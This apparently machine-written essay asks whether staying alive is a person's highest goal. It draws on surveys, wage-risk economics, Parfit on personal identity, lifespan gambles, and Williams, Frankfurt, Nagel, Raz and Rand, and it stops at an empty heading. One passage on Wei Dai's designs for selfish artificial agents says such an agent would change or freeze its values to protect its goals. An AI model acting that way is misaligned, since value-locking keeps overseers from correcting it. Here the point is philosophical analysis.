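Seriously ill people sometimes give similar answers about conditions they haven't experienced. *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes interviews with 180 hospital patients. A large proportion considered incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine, confinement to bed or constant confusion to be as bad as death or worse. If a woman would really rather die than be incontinent, avoiding that one problem matters more to her than survival, and even the mildest claim, that survival has the heaviest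 weight, is false of her.

The researchers themselves doubted that she would really rather die. When people think about one problem, they tend to forget everything that would stay the same, and they underestimate how well they would adapt. Some may also have pictured a general decline rather than incontinence alone. Answers can also change. AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary of a study that questioned 50 older people twice, reports that a condition someone rated worse than death could be rated better than death six months later.

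The tasks affect the answers as well:

- An earlier valuation study for England, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, put 5.1 per cent of conditions below zero. The older British scale had put over a third of its conditions there. It used a shorter questionnaire and a different procedure for very bad health.
- In *Does context matter?*, the proportion of conditions that British respondents rated worse than dead rose from 12.2 to 24.6 per cent when the researchers added that the person had three months to live and little support.
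- *Immediate Death* found that people in Trinidad and Tobago gave dying now a value below zero, although by the logic of the scale a life with no time left should score exactly zero. They seem to have disliked the suddenness, not only the loss of time.

The exact scores vary too widely to measure how much anyone wants to live. The finding that people are willing to trade is much more secure, since it appears under every procedure. A person who gave survival absolute priority would have no reason to give up healthy years, however the interviewer worded the question.

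### The price of a small risk

All of these tasks are hypothetical. People face real choices between money and danger at work. If a group of workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year for $1,320 more in pay, economists divide the money by the risk:

$1,320 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13.2 million

If 10,000 workers each receive $1,320 in extra wages for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive $13.2 million between them, and on average one of them dies. That total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's guidance uses this figure, in 2023 prices, to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. British official figures are much lower, at a little over £2 million, partly because they come from surveys rather than wages.

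No finite figure is possible for someone who gives survival absolute priority, unless the money could buy her more safety than the job took away. That exception matters a little, because people can spend higher pay on a safer car or a better doctor, but they also spend it on holidays. A more serious problem is that workers may not know the risk or may have no other job to go to, and then their pay is weak evidence of their preferences. The figure is also an average, so it can't rule out that a few people never make this trade.

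It is easy to misread $13.2 million as the sum for which someone would agree to die. Take a woman with lifetime resources of w, and suppose that the value of her life to her is √w if she lives and 0 if she dies. The smallest payment c that would persuade her to accept a risk of death q satisfies

(1 − q) √(w + c) = √w

If w is $6.6 million, which I have chosen to match the official figure, she asks for the following:

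| Risk of death | Payment she requires |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,320 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 2 | $19.8 million |
| Certain | No sum is enough |

A person can accept small risks of death for fairly little money but refuse to sell her life at any price. People who say they would never trade their lives for money may be right and still not give survival absolute priority. Evidence from wages and safety spending doesn't count against the milder claim that survival has the most weight.

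### Who wants to live to 120?

If people wanted survival above all, they would probably welcome a much longer life. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Only 38 per cent said they would, and 56 per cent said they wouldn't. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years above life expectancy at the time. Yet 68 per cent thought most other people would want the treatments.

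People answering that question weren't promised good health. In a survey of 1,000 Americans published in 2016, Yaniv Donner and colleagues did promise it, and roughly four in five respondents wanted to live to 120 or beyond. The two surveys used different recruitment methods and answer options, so the promise of health may not explain the whole gap. But it probably explains a good deal of it, since the obvious worry about being 115 is the state of one's body and mind.

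This shift is hard to explain if survival is the single source of a person's wants. If she valued health only because it kept her alive, then once she was guaranteed 120 years, it shouldn't matter to her whether she spent them in good health. The refusals in the Pew survey also count against the claim that survival has absolute priority, at least for the people who refused. They are weaker evidence against the claim that survival has the most weight, because someone who expects forty years of frailty may turn them down even though she values her life more than any other single thing.

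Questions about a distant old age are also easy to answer. A healthy man of 45 who says that 90 is enough doesn't have to refuse anything today, and he may feel differently at 89. One resident in the Swiss study said at 93 that she had had enough, but most of the residents, at an average age of 88 and in poor health, still reported a fairly strong will to live.

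## What counts as continuing, and how chances of it are ranked

Someone who puts survival above everything else should be able to say what would count as surviving if her body, brain and memory were separated. The Swiss nursing-home residents didn't face this question, because each had one body and one brain and would wake up the next morning as the same person who had gone to sleep. A person with this goal also needs a way to compare risks, because real choices are rarely between certain life and certain death. Her goal could therefore fail the test of definite content or the test of consistent ranking.

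### Body, brain and memory

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a way of travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy wakes up with his memories and even the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and somebody exactly like him takes over his life.

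"The same" can mean exactly alike, or it can mean one and the same thing. Two new billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. A white ball that someone paints red looks different but is still the same ball. People who want to go on existing usually have this second meaning in mind. A man may say that marriage will make him a different person, but he still expects to exist after the wedding.

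What has to continue for him to exist in that sense? It could be his body, his brain, or his memory and character. In the version of the physical view that Parfit takes most seriously, only enough of the brain to be the brain of a living person has to continue, since people survive the loss of much of their bodies. In ordinary life all these views give the same answer, but in some cases they don't:

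| What happens | Does the body continue? | Does the brain? | Do memory and character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons move the brain into a new body | No | Yes | Yes |
| A scanner destroys the traveller and a machine builds a copy | No | No | Yes |
| Memory and character disappear but the brain lives | Yes | Yes | No |

Advanced dementia comes close to the case in the bottom row. When hospital patients rated constant confusion as bad as death, some may have meant that such a life would be terrible, and others that it would no longer be theirs. A person whose highest goal is to survive should prolong even a terrible life if it would still be hers, but otherwise she would have nothing left to prolong.

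Our ancestors sometimes encountered dementia and head injuries, but they never encountered a machine that could copy a person. For nearly all of them, keeping the body alive was the only way to keep anything else, so selection had no opportunity to favour caring about the brain over caring about memories, or the reverse. Fitness doesn't settle the question either. An exact copy would have all of the traveller's genes, so their relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule) would be 1, and the copy's children would count for as much as the traveller's own. The same is true of an identical twin's children, yet people with an identical twin don't think the twin's survival would make their own death a small loss.

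### One person becomes two

Some people have survived a stroke or injury that destroyed half of the brain. Most people agree that a man would also survive if surgeons moved half of his brain into a new body and destroyed the rest. In his earlier article *Personal Identity*, Parfit discusses an operation imagined by the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons put each half into a different body. Two people wake up, each with the man's character and apparent memories of his life.

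There seem to be only three possible answers to what happened to him, and each has a problem. If he didn't survive, then he died because the operation succeeded with both halves, even though he would have lived if either half had been lost. If he survived as only one of the two people, something must favour that one, but both have equal claims to be him. If he is both of them, then one person can be asleep in Oslo and awake in Lima at the same time, and can die in one place while he goes on living in the other.

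Parfit concludes that the man was asking for the wrong thing. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) argues that the man's relation to each of the two people is intrinsically the same as it would have been to a sole survivor. When that relation branches, it can't be identity, because one person can't be two. So if the relation contains everything worth wanting in ordinary survival, the continuity of memory and character matters, rather than identity, and two people can both have that continuity.

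We can test this by supposing that a surgeon offers the man a choice between division, which always works, and a transplant of only one half of his brain, which fails one time in ten. If his goal is strictly his own continued existence, and division would end it, he should choose the riskier transplant. He should even be grateful if an accident destroyed the other half of his brain. Probably few people would see it this way, which counts in Parfit's favour.

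Parfit's other conclusion, that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival, is harder to accept. In a later version of the trip to Mars, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his copy over a video link. The copy loves the traveller's wife, will help raise his children, will finish his book, and can expect to live another forty years, but the traveller finds this only a little consoling.

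A week after either trip, there is a copy on Mars and the original on Earth is gone. The main difference is that with the new scanner, both are alive for a few days. Someone who would happily use the old machine but is horrified by the new one needs to explain why those days matter so much. She may have an answer, but she probably hadn't worked it out before she was asked, which suggests that her wish to survive had no definite meaning in such cases.

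### Selfishness as a design problem

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, wondered how a brain could come to favour one particular person at all. Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, looks for clues in the ways one could design a selfish artificial agent:

- It could care only about its own perceptions, so that "me" is whoever is receiving them.
- It could have fixed goals about the world that include a detailed description of itself.
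- It could start out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

A detailed description of the person would give the goal the most definite content, but Dai points out that people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. Turner's argument about the concept of death also applies here, because genes can't contain a description of a person whose experiences haven't happened yet.

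The other two designs have trouble with copying. Suppose someone is about to copy an agent that cares only about its own perceptions. One of the copies will then choose between one extra year for itself and two extra years for the other. Before the copying, the agent has no reason to favour either copy, so it wants the choice that gives two years. Afterwards, the copy choosing takes the one year for itself. The agent could foresee this and would want to change its values beforehand to prevent it. An agent whose concern narrows with each observation has the same problem, because the copies soon observe different things and stop caring about each other.

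One reader of Dai's essay replied that a brain doesn't need a description of itself, because it can point to itself. An instruction to open the tenth file on "this computer" works without describing the file, even after someone moves the computer to another room. Genes could build a concern for "this body" in much the same way. They connect a person's pain nerves only to her own brain, and much of the concern follows from that.

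This account explains everyday selfishness convincingly. But if someone copies the whole computer, the instruction opens one file on each machine. Similarly, pointing picks out a single person only when there is only one person to point to, so a concern that evolved this way does not settle cases of division or copying.

Dai also asks what people should do once they notice how their selfishness arose. An artificial agent whose concern had narrowed would freeze its current values, since that would serve them best. A person might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to reverse it, and if she reversed all of it, she would no longer be selfish.

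### When the picture of the world changes

Dai compares people to a robot that collects loose change around the house. Its goals refer to coins, sofas and floors. One day a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, which contains only particles, and the robot crashes because its goals no longer refer to anything in the model. The wish to go on existing similarly depends on a model in which persons are basic items. What should happen to that wish when someone learns that persons aren't basic?

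Yudkowsky had argued that because particles of the same kind have no individual identities in physics, there is no fact about whether a person tomorrow is made of the same ones as today, so it makes no sense to value that sort of continuity. Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, objected that pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either, and nobody proposes to stop caring about those. People seem to value physical and psychological continuity together. Most are reluctant to step into a scanner that will destroy them, and most would also refuse to have their brains slowly modified until they became someone with a very different mind. Dai recommends keeping both values for now, because a person who discards one by mistake may not be able to get it back.

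Some of Dai's readers doubted that people care about physical continuity, because audiences watch the crew of *Star Trek* use a transporter without alarm. Carl Shulman answered that the transporter looks like instant movement on screen. He thought audiences would react very differently if the machine slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy in a vat.

Yudkowsky replied that he still valued continuity, but now located it in causes and patterns rather than particles. Another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, distinguished pain, which may consist of physical processes even though it isn't basic, from "the very same particle", a phrase that may refer to nothing.

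That is a good reason not to care about particular particles, but it doesn't show that a person should stop caring about a particular brain. Parfit describes a wooden ship that sailors repair in harbour until, after fifty years, none of the original wood is left. It is still the same ship, and a brain can continue in the same way whatever is true of electrons. So a person can value the continuity of her brain, of her memories, or both without contradicting physics, but physics doesn't determine which she should choose when she can't have both.

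### Monks who deny a lasting self

Parfit thought that people who stopped believing in a deep, enduring self would have less reason to fear death. Buddhist philosophers have long taught the same. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan Buddhists in monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans.

Researchers asked 520 people how connected they expected to be to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The same people rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had an unchanging core. Larger groups thought about dying a year from now and rated, also from 1 to 7, how much the destruction of the self frightened them.

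In another task, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers varied how much time the stranger would gain, from a month or less to more than five years. The right-hand column shows how many people kept the medicine every time.

| Group | Connected to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
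|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Monastic Tibetans | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |

The monastics denied the self most firmly and feared its destruction most. Yet 95 per cent of them had said they used the absence of a lasting self as a reason not to fear death. When 30 senior Buddhist scholars answered as a good Buddhist ought to, their answers gave an average score of only 2.23 for fear of self-annihilation. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of that belief can't explain their fear. Their fear of self-annihilation stood out even though their overall fear of death was no higher than that of most groups.

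Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics still feel like the same person over time, whatever they believe. Everyone remembers the past and imagines the future from the inside, and doctrine may not change that feeling. They point out that in a famous Tibetan autobiography, Milarepa describes finding his mother's bones with the grief of someone who lived through it. Buddhists distinguish a belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an innate attachment that only long meditation can loosen. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't test whether meditation loosens that attachment.

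The monastics' choices in the medicine task have other possible explanations. They may have thought that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. Keeping the medicine also doesn't flatly contradict their beliefs, because they reported some connection to themselves a year ahead, and the extra months fell within that year. At five years, all of them answered zero. Their fear of self-annihilation is harder to reconcile with their beliefs, although someone who has studied the word "self" for years may understand such a question differently than an American does.

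### Self-concern without a theory

If the monastics' concern for themselves can outlast their belief in a self, perhaps it never depended on that belief. The philosopher Mark Johnston, whom Hidalgo (2024) calls the most influential critic of Parfit's view of persons, made a similar argument on other grounds. He argued that people care about themselves, their children and their friends without first working out what a person is. Their concern doesn't depend on a soul or any other deep fact, so learning that there isn't one gives them no reason to stop caring.

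In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit bases his case on what a person's existence consists in. Melting down a bronze statue destroys the statue but not the lump of bronze, so the two are distinct, although there is nothing to the statue beyond the bronze and its shape. A person's existence, he argues, likewise just consists in having a body, thoughts and experiences, so if survival matters, it must be because those things matter. Johnston objected that by this reasoning nothing matters, because everything consists of particles and no single particle is important. Parfit answered that he meant only cases in which the larger fact is the smaller facts under another description, and that pain isn't related to particles in this way.

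Johnston accepted that someone facing division could reasonably care about both of the resulting people. He saw this as extending ordinary concern to a very strange case, not as proof that identity is unimportant in normal ones. That seems right, and it means a person can want above all to stay alive without having a theory of the self. But if she decides to extend that wish to cover division, she is adding something that wasn't already part of it.

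Parfit imagines surgeons replacing some of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at 30. He is still there if they replace a few, but if they replace them all, he is gone and there is a copy of Garbo. It is hard to believe that a single extra cell somewhere in between makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, "Will that person be me?" is an empty question. One could draw a line anyway, but it would be irrational to treat one side as ordinary survival and the other as death.

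Someone who gives survival the most weight can accept this, because her concern for the resulting person can fade gradually as the surgeons replace more cells. It is a much bigger problem for someone who gives survival absolute priority, because she would sacrifice everything else to stay on the right side of a line she had drawn arbitrarily.

Other goals are indefinite in similar ways. If a mother wants her son to be happy and he is copied, she can't readily say which copy she means, but nobody would call her goal incoherent for that reason. Except in cases of dementia, the goal of self-continuation is definite enough for the choices people now face.

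### Alive on a given date, or for as long as possible

Suppose she decides that surviving means keeping a living brain. She still has to rank her options, and "survival comes first" doesn't tell her how. If L is the number of years she has left, there are at least three exact versions of the goal:

- **Set date:** choose the option with the highest chance of being alive at a date T, which is P(L > T).
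- **Expected years:** choose the option with the highest average lifespan, E(L).
- **Absolute priority:** compare the chances of surviving first, and consider anything else only if they are exactly equal.

Ranking options by the chance of being alive at a given date can give a different result from ranking them by expected years of life. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 30 more years for certain, while another gives her 60 years with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise kills her. The safe treatment gives her a better chance of being alive in ten years (100 per cent against 60), but the risky one gives her a better chance of being alive in 40 years (60 per cent against zero). The risky one also gives her more expected years, 36 against 30.

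A set date gives consistent rankings, but it leaves her indifferent between dying the day after it and living for another half-century. She might try to avoid this by always looking ten years ahead. Suppose she has a disease that will kill her in 15 years unless she has an operation, which today carries a 5 per cent risk of death. The operation would lower her chance of being alive in ten years, so she refuses it. Six years later, the disease is due to kill her within ten years, so she wants the operation, but by then it kills 40 per cent of patients. Both decisions follow her rule, but together they cut her chance of surviving the disease from 95 per cent to 60 per cent.

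### Doubling, again and again

Maximising expected years avoids these problems, because every year counts equally whenever it comes. But suppose she has 50 years left for certain, and someone offers her an 80 per cent chance of doubling them and a 20 per cent chance of dying at once. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 expected years, so she accepts. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. After n gambles,

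- her chance of having survived is 0.8ⁿ
- her lifespan if she has survived is 50 × 2ⁿ years
- her expected years, looking ahead from the start, are 50 × 1.6ⁿ

| Gambles | Years if she survives | Chance that she survives | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 128 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 33% | 524 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 11% | about 5,500 |

Maximising her expected years has given her an 89 per cent chance of dying almost immediately. Her choices are consistent, because she prefers ten gambles to none before, during and, if she survives, after taking them. But this is a strange way to try not to die. If the offers never run out, she also has no best plan, because stopping after any number of gambles is worse than taking one more, while never stopping means that she is certain to die.

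Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* makes each step much harder to refuse. The agent begins with an 80 per cent chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, a salesman will raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and lower the chance of getting it by one part in a million, to 79.99992 per cent. Further offers on the same terms are free. After about 2.3 billion of them, the agent's chance of living past the next hour is 1 in 10^1000. The salesman will then restore the original gamble for another penny, and most people would gladly pay, even though they would have spent two pennies to return to where they started.

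Yudkowsky based this on an argument of Dai's against unbounded utility, which is utility that can grow without limit. Someone can be led to accept the salesman's offers even if she values each extra year less than the one before. Suppose that the value of a lifespan is ln(1 + L). Someone with 50 certain years would then refuse the doubling gamble, because it is worth 0.8 × 4.62 = 3.69 to her, compared with 3.93 for what she has. But the salesman's first offer raises the logarithm from about 23 billion to more than 10^(10^10), so she still accepts it. steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, note that avoiding this apparently requires giving up maximising expected utility or putting an upper limit on utility.

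### What a limit costs

One way to set a limit is to let the value of L more years be

V = L / (L + 100)

which rises with L but never reaches 1. With this formula, she takes the doubling gamble twice. At 200 years she stops, because those years are worth 0.67 to her and an 80 per cent chance of 400 is worth only 0.64. Her overall chance of surviving the gambles is 64 per cent, which looks much more like the behaviour of someone who wants to live.

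Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any way of valuing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless view, such as maximising expected years, any certain good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something big enough. On a timid view, it is sometimes better to forgo even the largest gain than to accept a tiny extra risk. On a non-transitive view, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

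The limit makes her timid about risk. A certain 10,000 years is worth 0.9901 to her, and a 99 per cent chance of a longer life is worth less than 0.99, however long that life is. She therefore refuses a one per cent risk of losing them, even for a trillion years.

Beckstead and Thomas give another argument about saving lives that also applies to years of life. Suppose she has a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 years and will otherwise die now. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten, except that if she wins, there is a one-in-100 chance that she will get 9,999 years instead. She accepts. Each further offer multiplies the large prize by ten and takes another year off the small one. If she accepted every offer until the small prize was gone, she would have a 9.9 per cent chance of an enormous lifespan, which by her own values is slightly worse than what she began with. So she must refuse one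 of the offers. With this formula she refuses the seventh, turning down a 9.9 per cent chance of 100 billion years instead of 10 billion to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of living for 9,993 years rather than 9,994.

This is consistent, though it looks petty, and perhaps someone who could have 10 billion years wouldn't much care about having more. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that the value of happy years has a limit, though they cite Bernard Williams for the view that it does. Nobody can now offer a life of even 200 years, and over the lifespans people actually choose between, the value a person places on a longer life can rise quite steeply without making their ranking inconsistent.

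### Living by absolute priority

A person who gives survival absolute priority can also rank her options consistently, without going round in a circle, provided that she fixes a date. She ranks them by her chance of being alive on that date and uses other considerations only to break ties.

The date is essential. If "surviving" means never dying, and she is certain to die one day, every option gives her the same zero chance of surviving, so survival would never affect her decisions even though it ranked first. If she instead thought she might be able to live for ever, she would give up 40 certain years to raise her chance of it by one in a billion.

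Even with a date, her ranking breaks an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. Take three outcomes, from best to worst: being alive with an ice cream, being alive without one, and being dead. Continuity requires some probability p, between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between

- staying at home without an ice cream, and
- a gamble that gives her the ice cream with probability p and kills her with probability 1 − p.

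Most people would have such a p, though it would be extremely close to 1. She has none, because she stays at home even when p is 0.999999999 and wants the ice cream only when p is exactly 1. No single utility scale can represent her preferences, because if the ice cream is worth anything, no finite value for her life is large enough. Her preferences break the axiom without contradicting each other. They only mean that she wouldn't accept a lower chance of staying alive in return for anything else she values.

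That would be very hard to live with. Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so her other values would hardly ever affect what she did. She might still exercise and see friends, since both are usually good for health, but she would choose her friends by their effect on her chances and drop them when the estimates changed. She would give up her home, or let a stranger lose his, to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The wages people accept for dangerous work suggest that hardly anyone lives like this.

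She could avoid this problem by ignoring very small risks, but then she would fail the test of consistent ranking. Suppose she treats any two chances of surviving as equal if they differ by less than one in 10,000, and each trip for an ice cream carries a risk of one in 100,000. One trip is then better than none, two are better than one, and so on up to 20. But 20 trips carry a total risk of about two in 10,000, which is too large for her to ignore, so making none is better than making 20. Her preferences therefore form a circle. She can pass the test by counting every risk, however small, but then she has to give up even the first ice cream.

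## Wanting life for itself or for what it contains

A person can rank every risk to her life consistently and still want to live only as a means to other things, much as a traveller looks after a passport. In that case, staying alive can't be her top-level goal. The test is whether she would still want to live without the things she lives for.

### Categorical desires

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams wrote about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father gave her an elixir of life, and she has been 42 for 300 years. She has done everything that a woman of her character could want to do. Bored and indifferent, she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought she had run out of the desires that a wish to live depends on.

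He called these categorical desires, and contrasted them with desires that are conditional on being alive. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, gives an example of each from his own life. His desire to spend a weekend at the beach next summer is conditional. He wants the weekend only if he is still alive, so the desire gives him no reason to stay alive. His lifelong desire to see St Petersburg, where his grandfather was born, was categorical, because dying before he got there would have frustrated one of his goals in life.

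Williams argued that anyone who chooses to go on living must have some categorical desire, meaning one that doesn't take for granted that he will be alive. Suppose a man facing a very hard future wonders whether he wants to go through with it and decides that he does. Some desire must have settled the question, and it can't have been one that assumes he will be alive, like the desire for a weekend at the beach. Williams concluded that people want to go on living because their categorical desires require it, which would make the wish to live instrumental.

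The argument does not fully support this conclusion. A bare wish to live would also have settled the man's question, so by Williams's definition it is a categorical desire too. And some categorical desires give a person little reason to live. A mother may want her children to do well whether or not she is there to see it, and buy life insurance to help them. Her desire gives her a reason to stay alive only if she can do more for them than the insurance would.

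### Frankfurt's reply

Williams's later essay *Persons, Character, and Morality* holds that a person's projects propel him into the future and give him a reason for living. Harry Frankfurt quotes it in the second of his 2004 Stanford lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), and answers, "Surely Williams has it backward" (section 8). In Frankfurt's view, people take up projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored.

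He thinks Williams's account fits only people who are seriously depressed and need a special push to get from one moment to the next. Everyone else simply loves living, "presumably as an outcome of natural selection". People can love life without enjoying it, since many endure great suffering to stay alive. Even people miserable enough to want to die, he says, would much rather end the misery than their lives. He also points out that when we hear a man has defended his own life, we accept that he had a reason without first asking about his projects.

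That last point proves little. If a man chases a thief who has taken his wallet, nobody asks what he was planning to buy, although he values money only for what he can do with it. The reason is that nearly everyone has some use for money, just as nearly everyone has something to live for.

Williams had also allowed that categorical desires can be ordinary, and that people need not be very aware of them. He thought that if a person never asks whether his life has a point, that is a good sign that it does. Both philosophers therefore expect a contented person to get up in the morning without going through a list of projects, so ordinary behaviour can't show which is right.

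Frankfurt also assumes a lot when he writes "presumably". Selection certainly favoured keeping young people alive, but hunger, pain, curiosity and affection could have largely achieved that. What he calls the love of living might just be these many wants, which rarely all disappear at once. Or it might be a further want that grew out of them, as people can come to want a means for its own sake. In that case, the wish to live would have begun as Williams says and grown into what Frankfurt describes.

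### The value of experience

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that the mere survival of the body has no value for almost anyone. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between immediate death and an immediate coma that lasts until death 20 years later.

In a later version of the essay, Nagel says that experience itself has value. If we set aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". A life can therefore be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones, though perhaps not when there is too much that is bad. More life is also better than less. Bach had more of this good than Schubert, who died at 31, because Bach lived longer.

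de Ray (2022), in *Is the desire for life rational?*, uses a similar case to argue that people don't want life for its own sake, as one step in an argument for the existence of God. If they did, he says, they would prefer dreamless sleep for the rest of their lives to immediate annihilation, and they don't. But this shows only that they don't want unconscious life for its own sake. Someone who loves music for itself gets nothing from a concert she sleeps through, and nobody would conclude that she only wants music as a means to something else.

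A permanent coma causes a problem for someone who has decided that surviving means keeping a living brain. If she is indifferent between the coma and death, she wants conscious life, and her brain is a means to it.

Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues that Nagel's extra value leads to unacceptable results. Lee writes the value of a whole life as a sum:

total value = value of its contents + value of life itself

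Suppose each year of life is worth 1 point in itself, and an excellent life also contains good things worth 10 points a year. An excellent life of 80 years is then worth 80 + 800 = 880 points. A life of 900 years in which a person experiences nothing but grey, with no pleasure, knowledge or desires, is worth 900 points, so by this measure it is better than the excellent life.

One could say instead that life itself is worth 80 points however long it lasts. A life of 73 years with 1 point of suffering a year is then worth 7 points, so it is worth living, as Nagel would want. But a one-minute life with the same 73 points of suffering would also be worth living, although the suffering would be about 38 million times as intense. Lee concludes that life itself is neutral.

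A value that rises with the length of life and then levels off avoids both results. Let life itself be worth

100 × L / (L + 100)

points after L years. A grey life is then worth less than 100 points however long it lasts, while the excellent life is worth 844. A minute of life adds almost nothing to set against suffering, but a life of 73 years with half a point of suffering a year is still worth living. Lee argues that every version of Nagel's view faces some form of the dilemma, and this one does have an awkward result. A wonderful life that ended at five would be worth about 55 points, less than a long enough grey one. That is easier to accept than the other results, partly because it is so hard to imagine centuries of grey.

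Lee's argument is also about what is good for a person rather than what she wants. A stamp collector can want a worthless stamp for its own sake, and a person can want to keep having experiences even if experience has no value in itself.

### Life as a conditional good

Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, also denies that life is good in itself. He calls it a precondition of good, and normally a conditional good. He thinks the value of staying alive depends on the activities, relationships and experiences the extra life would contain, or perhaps on those it is reasonable to expect. Raz therefore accepts a version of Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us. He can agree with Nagel that many experiences are good, but not that life has some value whatever it contains.

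MacLean describes another of Raz's examples, in which a man will die within a week. A genie offers him five more years if he gives up ten years of his past, with all their experiences and memories. Raz thinks most people would accept, although it would leave them with five fewer years in total. MacLean can't imagine losing ten years of his past and still being himself, but he agrees that people want more life ahead of them rather than a higher total.

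### Someone with no projects left

Imagine an 81-year-old violin maker who had to stop working because of arthritis. Her husband and closest friends have died, and she no longer cares for the music she used to follow. She can't name anything she still wants to do, but she doesn't want to die.

Williams could explain her case in two ways. She may have categorical desires that don't come to mind when someone asks, such as wanting to see how a neighbour's baby turns out. Or she may only dread dying, which would explain her reluctance to die without giving her anything to live for. Both are possible, but if Williams's defenders insist that everyone who wants to live must have a hidden categorical desire, no case could count against his view.

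Frankfurt's view can explain why a woman with no project still doesn't want to die, because he thinks she never needed one to love living. But not wanting to die doesn't show that she loves living. She may be frightened of her last illness and feel nothing about the years before it. Her case would be better evidence for Frankfurt if she were glad to hear from her doctor that she probably had ten years left rather than two.

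Nagel would say she had good reason to be glad. She still sees the light change in the afternoon and hears people in the street, and he thinks such experience is worth having even when it isn't especially pleasant. She would have none of it in a coma, so the promise of 20 more years in that state shouldn't comfort her.

Raz would want to know what the ten years were likely to contain. In an earlier chapter of *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), he argues that a person's attachments to people, goals and parts of the world make her life meaningful to her. Telling a depressed person about the great art in museums is more likely to make her gloomier, because her own life lacks meaning, however much value there is in the world. But people can form new attachments at 81, and treatment for depression can bring old ones back. So her wish to live may be reasonable even if she can't yet say what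 she would live for.

MacLean's mother came fairly close to this case. At 85 she had Alzheimer's disease and could hardly take part in meaningful activities or conversation. When her son mentioned plans more than six months ahead, she dismissed them as irrelevant. Yet she exercised regularly, ate carefully and took her medicines every day. MacLean thinks she had a "raw desire" to live, but no interest in being alive at a later date.

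But she also enjoyed company and walks, so she had some reasons to live. She may have kept to her routine out of habit, trust in her doctor or a wish to feel well that week. Her case is still awkward for Williams if categorical desires have to be projects, because she looked after her life with hardly any plans for it. It is weaker evidence that she wanted life apart from anything it contained.

### Rand's argument

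The novelist Ayn Rand went much further than Frankfurt. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), she argued that a living thing's own life is its ultimate value, roughly as follows:

1. To value something is to act to gain or keep it.
2. Only a being that can gain or lose by its actions can act in this way.
3. The most basic thing to gain or lose is existence, and only living things keep or lose it through what they do.
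4. So only living things can have values, and being alive makes all their other values possible.
5. So a living thing's own life is its ultimate value, and everything else it values is a means to that.

To support step 2, Rand imagined a robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged or changed. She thought it could have no values, because nothing it did would make any difference to it.

Robert Nozick replied in *On the Randian Argument* (1971). *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2015), which is dismissive of his arguments, reports that he asked whether someone could program a machine to value things that didn't affect it. People can also value what won't affect them, so the point doesn't depend on the machine, whose values a defender of Rand might attribute to its programmer. A woman who plants an oak wood for people to enjoy in 200 years values their enjoyment,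 though she has nothing to gain from it.

Check Your Premises, the Ayn Rand Society's blog, quotes two objections from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand*. One is that Rand assumes nothing can harm a non-living thing, which she needs to prove. Real robots can break, sometimes through their own failures, so by her reasoning they could have values without being alive.

The other objection is more damaging because it applies even if only living things can have values. Someone who accepts that premise could still regard survival as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one dedicated to the glory of God.

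### Preconditions and final ends

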